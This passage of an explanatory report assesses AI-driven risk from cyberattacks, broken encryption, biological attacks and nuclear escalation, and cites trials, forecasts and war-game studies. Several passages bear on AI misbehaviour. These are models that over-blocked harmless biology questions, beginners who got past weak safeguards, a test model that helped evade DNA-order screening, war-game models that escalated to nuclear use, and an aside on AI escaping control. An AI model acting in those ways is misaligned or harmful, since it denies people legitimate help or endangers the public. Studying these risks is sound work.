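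This was a sacrifice by the company, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because hacking draws on general programming and reasoning skills that a developer can't remove without ruining the product. People who download the model can also train it further on the missing material. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

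The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting dangerous capabilities gains only a little time. Keeping every model closed would not end the problem, since the attackers in the NCSC's account also bought illegal access to closed models.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a payment or software update is genuine. It relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. Unlike an ordinary vulnerability, which affects one program, a serious weakness in a widely used encryption method could affect every bank, government and phone that relies on it.

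On 2 December 2026 American officials announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

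Both companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Ollie Whitehouse, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that people "should not worry about their bank account security". About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, and the companies say their findings do not affect the American standards for it.

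Three American agencies jointly said that the encryption flaws found by AI models did not present an "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). One of the three, the National Security Agency, separately called the flaws "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, because a weakness that is too hard to exploit today may become usable later. Researchers expect the attacks to improve, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). A hostile government can also record encrypted messages now and try to read them in a few years.

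The danger therefore depends on whether organisations replace the old encryption before somebody else repeats the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The NCSC has not changed its timetable, which gives Britain's highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Since two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, another laboratory may well do so in the next four years.

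Outsiders can't judge how close the weaknesses are to being usable in a practical attack. The announcement is good evidence that AI can find faults human experts had missed, but weak evidence of how much damage will follow.

### How much could one attack cost?

The most expensive cyberattack on record, NotPetya, didn't involve AI. Russian military hackers released the program in June 2017 to destroy data on computers in Ukraine, and it spread around the world within hours. Its victims included the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. Maersk had to rebuild its network of 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The company recovered partly by luck, because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected the only surviving copy of some essential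 data.

One such event can outweigh a great many smaller ones. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary break-ins in a year cost $1 million each, or $1 billion in total. If a NotPetya happens in the same year, it accounts for

10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

of the loss. Japan's breach reports and the 1.4% figure mostly describe ordinary attacks, so they tell us little about the chance of another NotPetya.

Most criminals have no reason to cause a catastrophe, because they want to be paid. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. We should therefore expect theft and extortion to increase before purely destructive attacks do. But AI also reduces the skill needed for a destructive attack, and attackers may not control where it spreads. The Russian hackers behind NotPetya presumably did not mean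 to hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. Dario Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, tens of times more than NotPetya did. That is possible, but the attack on Hugging Face that prompted his warning did very little damage.

Insurers have tried to estimate the cost of a much larger attack. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes a scenario in which hackers damage 50 power generators in the northeastern United States. About 93 million people lose electricity, some for a day and others for weeks. The cost to the American economy is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version. In a second Lloyd's scenario, from 2023, hackers disrupt a major payments system, so businesses around the world cannot pay or be paid normally. The average estimated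 loss is $3.5 trillion over five years, rising to $16 trillion in the most severe version.

These scenarios are stress tests, not forecasts. Each calculates the cost of an extreme but possible event, and both predate AI agents that could do much hacking. They are useful evidence that a cyberattack could ruin many people financially, but they don't show that one is likely to. Lloyd's takes the possibility seriously enough that since 2023 it has required cyber insurance policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. An insurer can pay for thousands of unrelated break-ins, but perhaps not for one attack that hits most of its customers at once.

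### Could hackers cause mass death?

Cyberattacks have probably killed people already, though not many. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, examines ransomware attacks on American hospitals, in which criminals lock a hospital's files and demand payment. It estimates that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The total would be higher, because the estimate leaves out patients with other insurance.

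A long power failure is the most obvious way for hackers to kill more. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by working the equipment by hand. A natural disaster gives a better idea of what a longer failure can do. In February 2021 a winter storm left more than 4.5 million Texan homes without power, many of them for days. The state, which had about 29 million people, counted 246 deaths. If the whole world suffered at the same rate, the toll would be

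(246 / 29,000,000) × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 68,000

BuzzFeed News estimated that about 700 people died in Texas, which would raise the global figure to about 190,000. Either global toll would be terrible, but a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be thousands of times larger.

This calculation doesn't apply to a failure that lasts for months, because deaths would rise much faster once water, food and fuel ran out. Some people have claimed that a year without electricity would kill 90% of Americans. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a congressman took that figure from a novel, and the head of an official commission agreed that it was about right. They were discussing a nuclear explosion high above the country, which would damage equipment everywhere at once, and neither had a study of how many people would die.

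Hackers would find it much harder to cause a failure of that length. They would have to disable many grids that use different equipment and keep them down while thousands of engineers tried to repair them and other countries sent help. Physical damage would be the worst case, because large transformers can take more than a year to replace. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*. But an attack on infrastructure can be anything from a stolen password to a blackout, and no attack so far has come close to disabling a whole country for months.

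A cyberattack is more likely to contribute to mass death indirectly. It might help start a war between nuclear powers, for example, or give an AI that had escaped control the computers it needed to keep running.

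## How much does AI raise the danger of a biological attack?

AI models now answer practical questions about viruses better than most virologists, but in the largest laboratory trial so far they gave beginners little measurable help. The trial used models from 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Experts think AI could make a deadly human-caused epidemic several times more likely, though it would still be unlikely in any one year.

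Biological attacks are much rarer than cyberattacks, but a single successful one could kill far more people, because an infectious disease keeps spreading without further help from the attacker.

### Knowledge is one barrier among several

How much AI raises the danger depends on what people can do with it that they couldn't do without it. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives an attacker no new ability, however alarming its answer looks, because the attacker could have read the textbook.

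Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to find a plan that could work, obtain equipment and materials, do skilled laboratory work and release the result so that it spreads, all without attracting attention. Failure at any stage can end the attempt. Suppose that a would-be attacker has a 20% chance of finding a workable plan and a 1% chance of managing everything else. The chance of success is

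0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2%

A model that always supplied a workable plan would raise the attacker's chance of success from 0.2% to 1%. But if the attacker already had an 80% chance of finding a plan, the same model would only raise it from 0.8% to 1%. To increase the danger much further, AI would have to help with the other stages too.

Past attacks suggest that those stages are hard. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Skilled people can carry out deadly biological attacks, however. In 2001 someone killed five Americans by posting letters containing dangerous bacteria, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory.

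### From attack plans to exam questions

Early research tested only the planning stage. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared plans that teams of researchers wrote with and without language models. The teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours. Experts rated the plans on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, the teams with models scored 0.22 points lower on average than those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The highest-scoring team concentrated on getting round the models' safeguards, but one team's result is weak evidence.

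RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk of a biological attack. That was a fair reading of a small experiment, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and we can infer little from it about today's models.

By 2025 models were doing very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed, and the person or model must pick every correct statement from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

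Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could use that knowledge. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology written and computer-based tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

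The experts had at most half an hour for each question, so more time might have narrowed the gap. Only ten of the beginners took the written and multiple-choice tests, so the result is less certain for people in general. The models alone often did better than the beginners who used them, so many participants either asked poor questions or ignored good answers. Still, the study is strong evidence that AI can help an untrained person solve difficult biological problems on a computer.

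### The laboratory trial

The research organisation Active Site tested whether this help extends to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial with 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

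The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or more than doubled the chance of success.

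The trial's main weakness is that so few participants completed the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would do so. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against the idea that a 2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months, but much weaker evidence that AI gave them no help.

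The trial also shows that a lack of training is not an absolute barrier, even without AI. Five people with almost no experience learned the core tasks from the internet in eight weeks. But the tasks were simplified, the participants didn't have to combine them into a complete project, and the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so none of the five showed that they could make a weapon.

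### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The participants had access to OpenAI's o3, which had matched a group of top virologists on the written test. The usual explanation for their poor results is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something or watching others do it. A model can explain how healthy cells should look, but a beginner still has to recognise them under a microscope. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. Beginners may also fail to notice a wrong answer or not know what to ask next, whereas written tests pose clear questions in expert language.

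Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report on a re-examination of the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks by RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological disasters. They looked at a design decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people had got it right, and 12 of those went on to complete the laboratory work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used a design that could work. The success rate among people with a sound design was therefore not

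12 / 56 ≈ 21%

but

12 / 29 ≈ 41%

Manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. The 29 may also have been more able than the others, so we can't assume that 41% of everyone would have succeeded with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of beginners using them in a laboratory.

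#### What each side infers

Sceptics think the trial confirms that carrying out biological work is much harder than describing it. A real attacker would also have to find materials and a place to work, and hide the project from neighbours, suppliers and the police. Few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and fewer still have the patience and ability to do it with a disease. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) links policymakers' growing concern to a flurry of media reports that often featured the heads of think tanks and technology companies.

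Those who worry about AI-assisted attacks reply that an attacker's lack of experience offers little protection. SecureBio's Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow living cells to the required standard, which the organisers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But growing cells is only one part of the work, and outsiders can't properly check the claim about the simplest route because responsible scientists won't publish the details.

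The sceptics are probably right that most people who tried would fail. But their opponents are right that an average result can't rule out rare successes, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The risk therefore depends as much on how many people try as on how much AI helps each of them, and no laboratory trial can measure how many will try.

### What the newest models can do

AI companies test their models for biological risk before releasing them. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the model against two thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower one, meaning it could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the higher one, which requires a model to replace the rare experts needed to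 develop new weapons.

The lower rating is a serious admission and is hard to reconcile with the view that chatbots only repeat what is on the internet. But the rating is the company's judgement of what the model could do, and doesn't measure whether beginners can make anything with its help.

To test its next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists use it on demanding research problems, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet none of the teams' proposals scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model reviewed research and ran calculations well, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

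Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached the higher threshold, but complains that Anthropic never explained what result would have shown that it had. Without such a rule, a company could keep deciding that each small improvement falls short of the threshold. SecureBio independently tested OpenAI's latest model and also found no sudden jump in biological ability. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models, which were already highly capable.

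Biological design tools, which are AI models that learn from genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text, are a concern as well as chatbots. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes how researchers at the Arc Institute used one to write the complete genetic code of viruses that infect bacteria, and some of these viruses worked. Such viruses can't infect people. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, disputes how new they were, and compares the result to training a model on many copies of a famous poem and then praising it for writing something very similar. But eukaryote still wants the researchers to stop, since later versions may do better. These tools matter most for experts, who could use them to attempt things that nobody has done before, and do much less for a beginner who struggles with basic laboratory work.

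#### The international assessment

Yoshua Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February with contributions from about 100 experts. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, the report found that general-purpose AI can write laboratory instructions and help people troubleshoot experiments, but that practical barriers to making weapons leave substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real-world risk.

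Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026) quotes the report as saying that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. Failing to exclude a possibility doesn't show that it is likely, but it can justify precautions if they are cheap and the possible harm is enormous. Fattahi's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the report's figure that 23% of the best-performing specialised tools have potential for misuse. That doesn't mean that 23% would let somebody make a weapon, and many useful scientific instruments have some potential for misuse.

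### How many deaths should we expect?

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The general forecasters gave similar answers, although superforecasters have usually been far less worried than specialists about extinction from AI.

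Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. By their own forecasts, the experts should then have raised their estimate of the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Over ten years, a constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3%, and a risk of 1.5% a year adds up to about 14%.

The researchers also asked experts to suppose that AI let half of all non-experts make a living virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that case at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if there were also measures to stop people getting round models' restrictions and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

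To turn these probabilities into expected deaths, we need to know how many people an epidemic would kill. The forecast covers any toll above 100,000, so that figure gives a minimum. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a higher one. Its model estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The implied average toll is

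12,000 / (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

A pandemic as deadly as the first two years of Covid-19 would kill about 15 million people. The table shows each death toll multiplied by the experts' probabilities.

| Situation | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year if the toll is 100,000 | If it is 1.4 million | If it is 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 4,200 | 45,000 |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 | 21,000 | 225,000 |
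| AI lets half of non-experts make a virus | 1.25% | 1,250 | 17,500 | 187,500 |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 5,600 | 60,000 |

With the middle toll, AI that matches the virologists adds about 17,000 expected deaths a year. In the other situation, safeguards prevent about 12,000. These figures are averages over many possible futures. Nearly every year would pass without such an epidemic, but an epidemic in a bad year could kill millions.

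Oddly, the experts gave a slightly lower risk to a world in which half of all non-experts can make a virus than to one in which a model has passed a difficult exam, though the first should be far more dangerous. They may have taken the exam result as a sign that AI would have other dangerous abilities too, but more likely people can't judge such small probabilities very precisely. The forecasts also cover any epidemic that people cause, which presumably includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

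The later laboratory trial gives another reason for caution about the 1.5%. If AI multiplied the whole risk by 1.42, the trial's central estimate, the baseline would rise only from 0.3% to about 0.43%. Even the top of the trial's range would raise it to just under 0.8%. The calculation is crude, because AI might also help with planning, and experts may gain more from it than beginners do. But it suggests that the experts overestimated what the models of 2025 could do for an attacker. The experts and superforecasters who predicted the trial's results also expected AI to help beginners much more than it did.

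### How well do the safeguards work?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs, called classifiers, that scan conversations and block suspicious ones. Some also limit the least restricted version of a model to users they have vetted. For example, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same model, but only approved organisations can use Mythos for sensitive biology.

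Older safeguards did not stop many people. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses. More recently, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers switched off, and it rarely refused to help evade the checks on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all their protections had refused throughout. The case shows why companies need more than one layer of protection, and why it helps to let outsiders look for gaps before release.

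Safeguards also hinder legitimate scientists, who ask many of the questions an attacker would. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology conversations the model blocked by about 85%, because too many of them were harmless. It kept blocking riskier subjects such as virology. A month later, the company described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) notes that no law required Anthropic to block these users. The cases are evidence that worrying requests occur, but they don't show that the scientists intended harm. They also involved trained researchers, so they are little evidence of how AI helps beginners.

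As with hacking, developers can't enforce any of this on an open-weight model, so controls outside the model are more important. The Belfer Center at Harvard proposes that DNA suppliers screen nearly all orders, verify their customers' identities and report those who fail the checks. A central system would look for suspicious patterns across companies. These rules would apply whether the buyer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course, and would be useful even if the critics are right that AI adds little.

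Restricting information and supplies would do less against governments than against a lone attacker, because governments can make their own materials and employ their own experts. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on an analysis that recommends nine layers of defence, because these restrictions may stop a lone attacker, but stopping a state will mostly depend on deterrence by other countries.

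### AI on the side of the defenders

The same abilities can help people prevent and treat disease. Scientists at the University of Cambridge used AI to design a vaccine against a whole family of coronaviruses, including the one that causes Covid-19. Cara (2026), in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working*, calls it the first vaccine designed completely with AI to reach a human trial. In healthy volunteers, it appeared safe and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses. An early trial can't show that the vaccine prevents illness. If the vaccine does, and the same approach works for flu and Ebola as the team hopes, doctors could have some protection ready before a new strain appears.

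Designing vaccines faster will not be enough in an emergency. Researchers designed one of the main Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic code in January 2020, but the first large vaccination campaigns in Europe and America began only that December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. An attacker doesn't need to test a disease for safety or win a regulator's approval, so AI could help attackers sooner than it helps defenders.

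Earlier detection may therefore save more lives than faster vaccine design. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), describes AI as fundamentally changing how people build systems to watch for disease. If infections double every week, health officials who discover an outbreak four weeks earlier find

1 / 2^4 = 1/16

as many cases. At that size they may still be able to trace and isolate everyone who is infected. But software can only analyse the samples it receives, and somebody has to pay for nurses, laboratories and sewage testing in the places where an outbreak might begin.

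## Does AI make war between great powers more likely?

AI could make war between great powers more likely in three ways. Leaders could act on bad advice from an AI, or let it make military decisions for them. Autonomous weapons, which attack without a person approving each target, could turn a small clash into a large one before anyone could stop it. A state could attack a rival because it feared the rival's lead in AI. Researchers have some evidence on the first danger, nearly all of it from simulated crises. They have much less on the second, and the third rests on theory.

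Even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war would matter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. If AI raised the yearly chance of such a war by only 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss would be

0.0001 × 5,000,000,000 = 500,000 lives a year

### How language models play war games

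Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions. Nobody has seen how a language model would affect a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have made models play the leaders of imaginary countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports 150 simulations with five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, copies of a single model led eight countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions. The researchers gave each act of de-escalation −2 points, posturing 4, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60, so it took 30 acts of de-escalation to offset one nuclear attack. No model's score fell significantly. GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26, even in a scenario that began without a conflict.

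GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up about 0.2% or less of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. They made up about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without safety training, whose stated reason in one case was "We have it! Let's use it." Safety training therefore seems to make nuclear attacks much less likely.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Whoever chose the more aggressive option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game.

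At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the crisis escalated to threats of strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of each model's games in which that model reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
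| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear moves made the opponent back down only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline but in every game with one. Payne's deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. But the result suggests that a model can pass a safety test and still behave very differently when it is about to lose.

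#### How much of this comes from the rules?

The scoring makes Payne's results less surprising. A player who made a concession would lose territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much, and the score did not count civilian deaths. The program also replaced some moves at random with more extreme ones, to simulate accidents. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counted 46 such accidents and objected that each model's totals include them. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were such accidents, although it had already chosen extreme moves. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

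In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got a different result with different rules. They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, and did so again when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

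League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to have found the cause. If they are right, the rules of the earlier studies partly produced their results. That would be only mildly reassuring, because a government in a crisis also has objectives and would probably give them to its AI.

The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of these problems because there is no territory for the models to win. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the details and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or conflict, models chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. They recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%,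 depending on the model.

The answers were also inconsistent. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Real differences in policy may explain that gap, but they can't explain why a model's answers to identical questions changed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

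Payne's 95% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war. But the studies give good evidence that a model's advice can change with the rules, deadline or language, or for no visible reason.

### Do the games matter if people stay in command?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would run a real crisis. They attribute the models' aggression to training on published writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. Governments add to the problem by publicly exaggerating their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed.

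Their objection is right about who decides. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader who makes the final decision may still rely on a machine's description of events. Jensen and colleagues also mention an American–Chinese war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Neither that study nor the others show how a real leader would respond to a model's advice.

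One case shows how much can depend on a person's doubts. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system warned of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

AI could make such mistakes either more or less dangerous. Suppose that a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and that people fail to recognise 1% of them. The yearly chance of acting on a false alarm is

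0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%

If officers came to trust an AI system so much that they missed 10% of its false alarms, the chance would rise to 1% a year. If the system also produced a tenth as many false alarms, the chance would return to 0.1%. Keeping people involved therefore protects much less if they stop questioning the machine, though better information can make up for some of that complacency.

Commanders have good reasons to be sceptical of a tool that gives different answers to the same question, but they also have reasons to rely on one if a missile could arrive within half an hour. Payne cites experiments in which nuclear threats seemed more credible when backed by an automated system, because leaders would have less chance to back down. A government could therefore be tempted to give up some control on purpose.

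*By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) reports that researchers at RAND thought AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take potentially apocalyptic risks. For example, if AI could find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile missiles, the rival might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate, even if humans still made every launch decision.

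Nuclear deterrence has prevented a war between the great powers for about 80 years, through many technological changes and several false alarms. That is some reason for calm, but the record predates AI, and leaders may behave differently once they have it.

### Autonomous weapons

In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone without human direction. The report shows that the technology exists, but not that it could start a war between great powers.

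Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, fears a "flash war", in which opposing machines respond to each other faster than people can follow. He compares this to the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points in minutes. Prices recovered after the Chicago exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but two armies have no equivalent institution that can pause both sides.

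Uncrewed weapons can also make it easier to avoid a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump cancelled a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. People flew that drone remotely, so the case is weak evidence about machines that choose their own targets, but it shows that a leader can face less pressure to retaliate after losing a machine than after losing a crew. No one knows which effect would be stronger in a clash between American and Chinese forces.

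### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

The best-known argument that it might comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. It has four steps:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces.
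2. If the country lost control of the system instead, its rivals would be in danger too.
3. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by destroying data centres.
4. Since every country would expect this, none would dare to race for superintelligence.

The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They present it as a way to keep the peace, but it would work only if countries were willing to attack each other.

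That depends on how a leader compares the risks. Suppose that a leader thinks domination by a rival would be half as bad as nuclear war, that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it, and that sabotage has a 10% chance of causing nuclear war. If p is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise lead to domination, sabotage is worth the risk only if

p × 0.5 × 0.5 > 0.10

so p must be above 40%. If sabotage had only a 20% chance of working, even certain domination would not justify it. The argument therefore needs a leader who is fairly sure about both the rival's progress and the success of an attack.

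Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that leaders could be sure of either. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a rival could hide its work or rebuild a damaged data centre. The attack could also provoke nuclear retaliation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because MAIM depends on a constant threat to attack first, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack.

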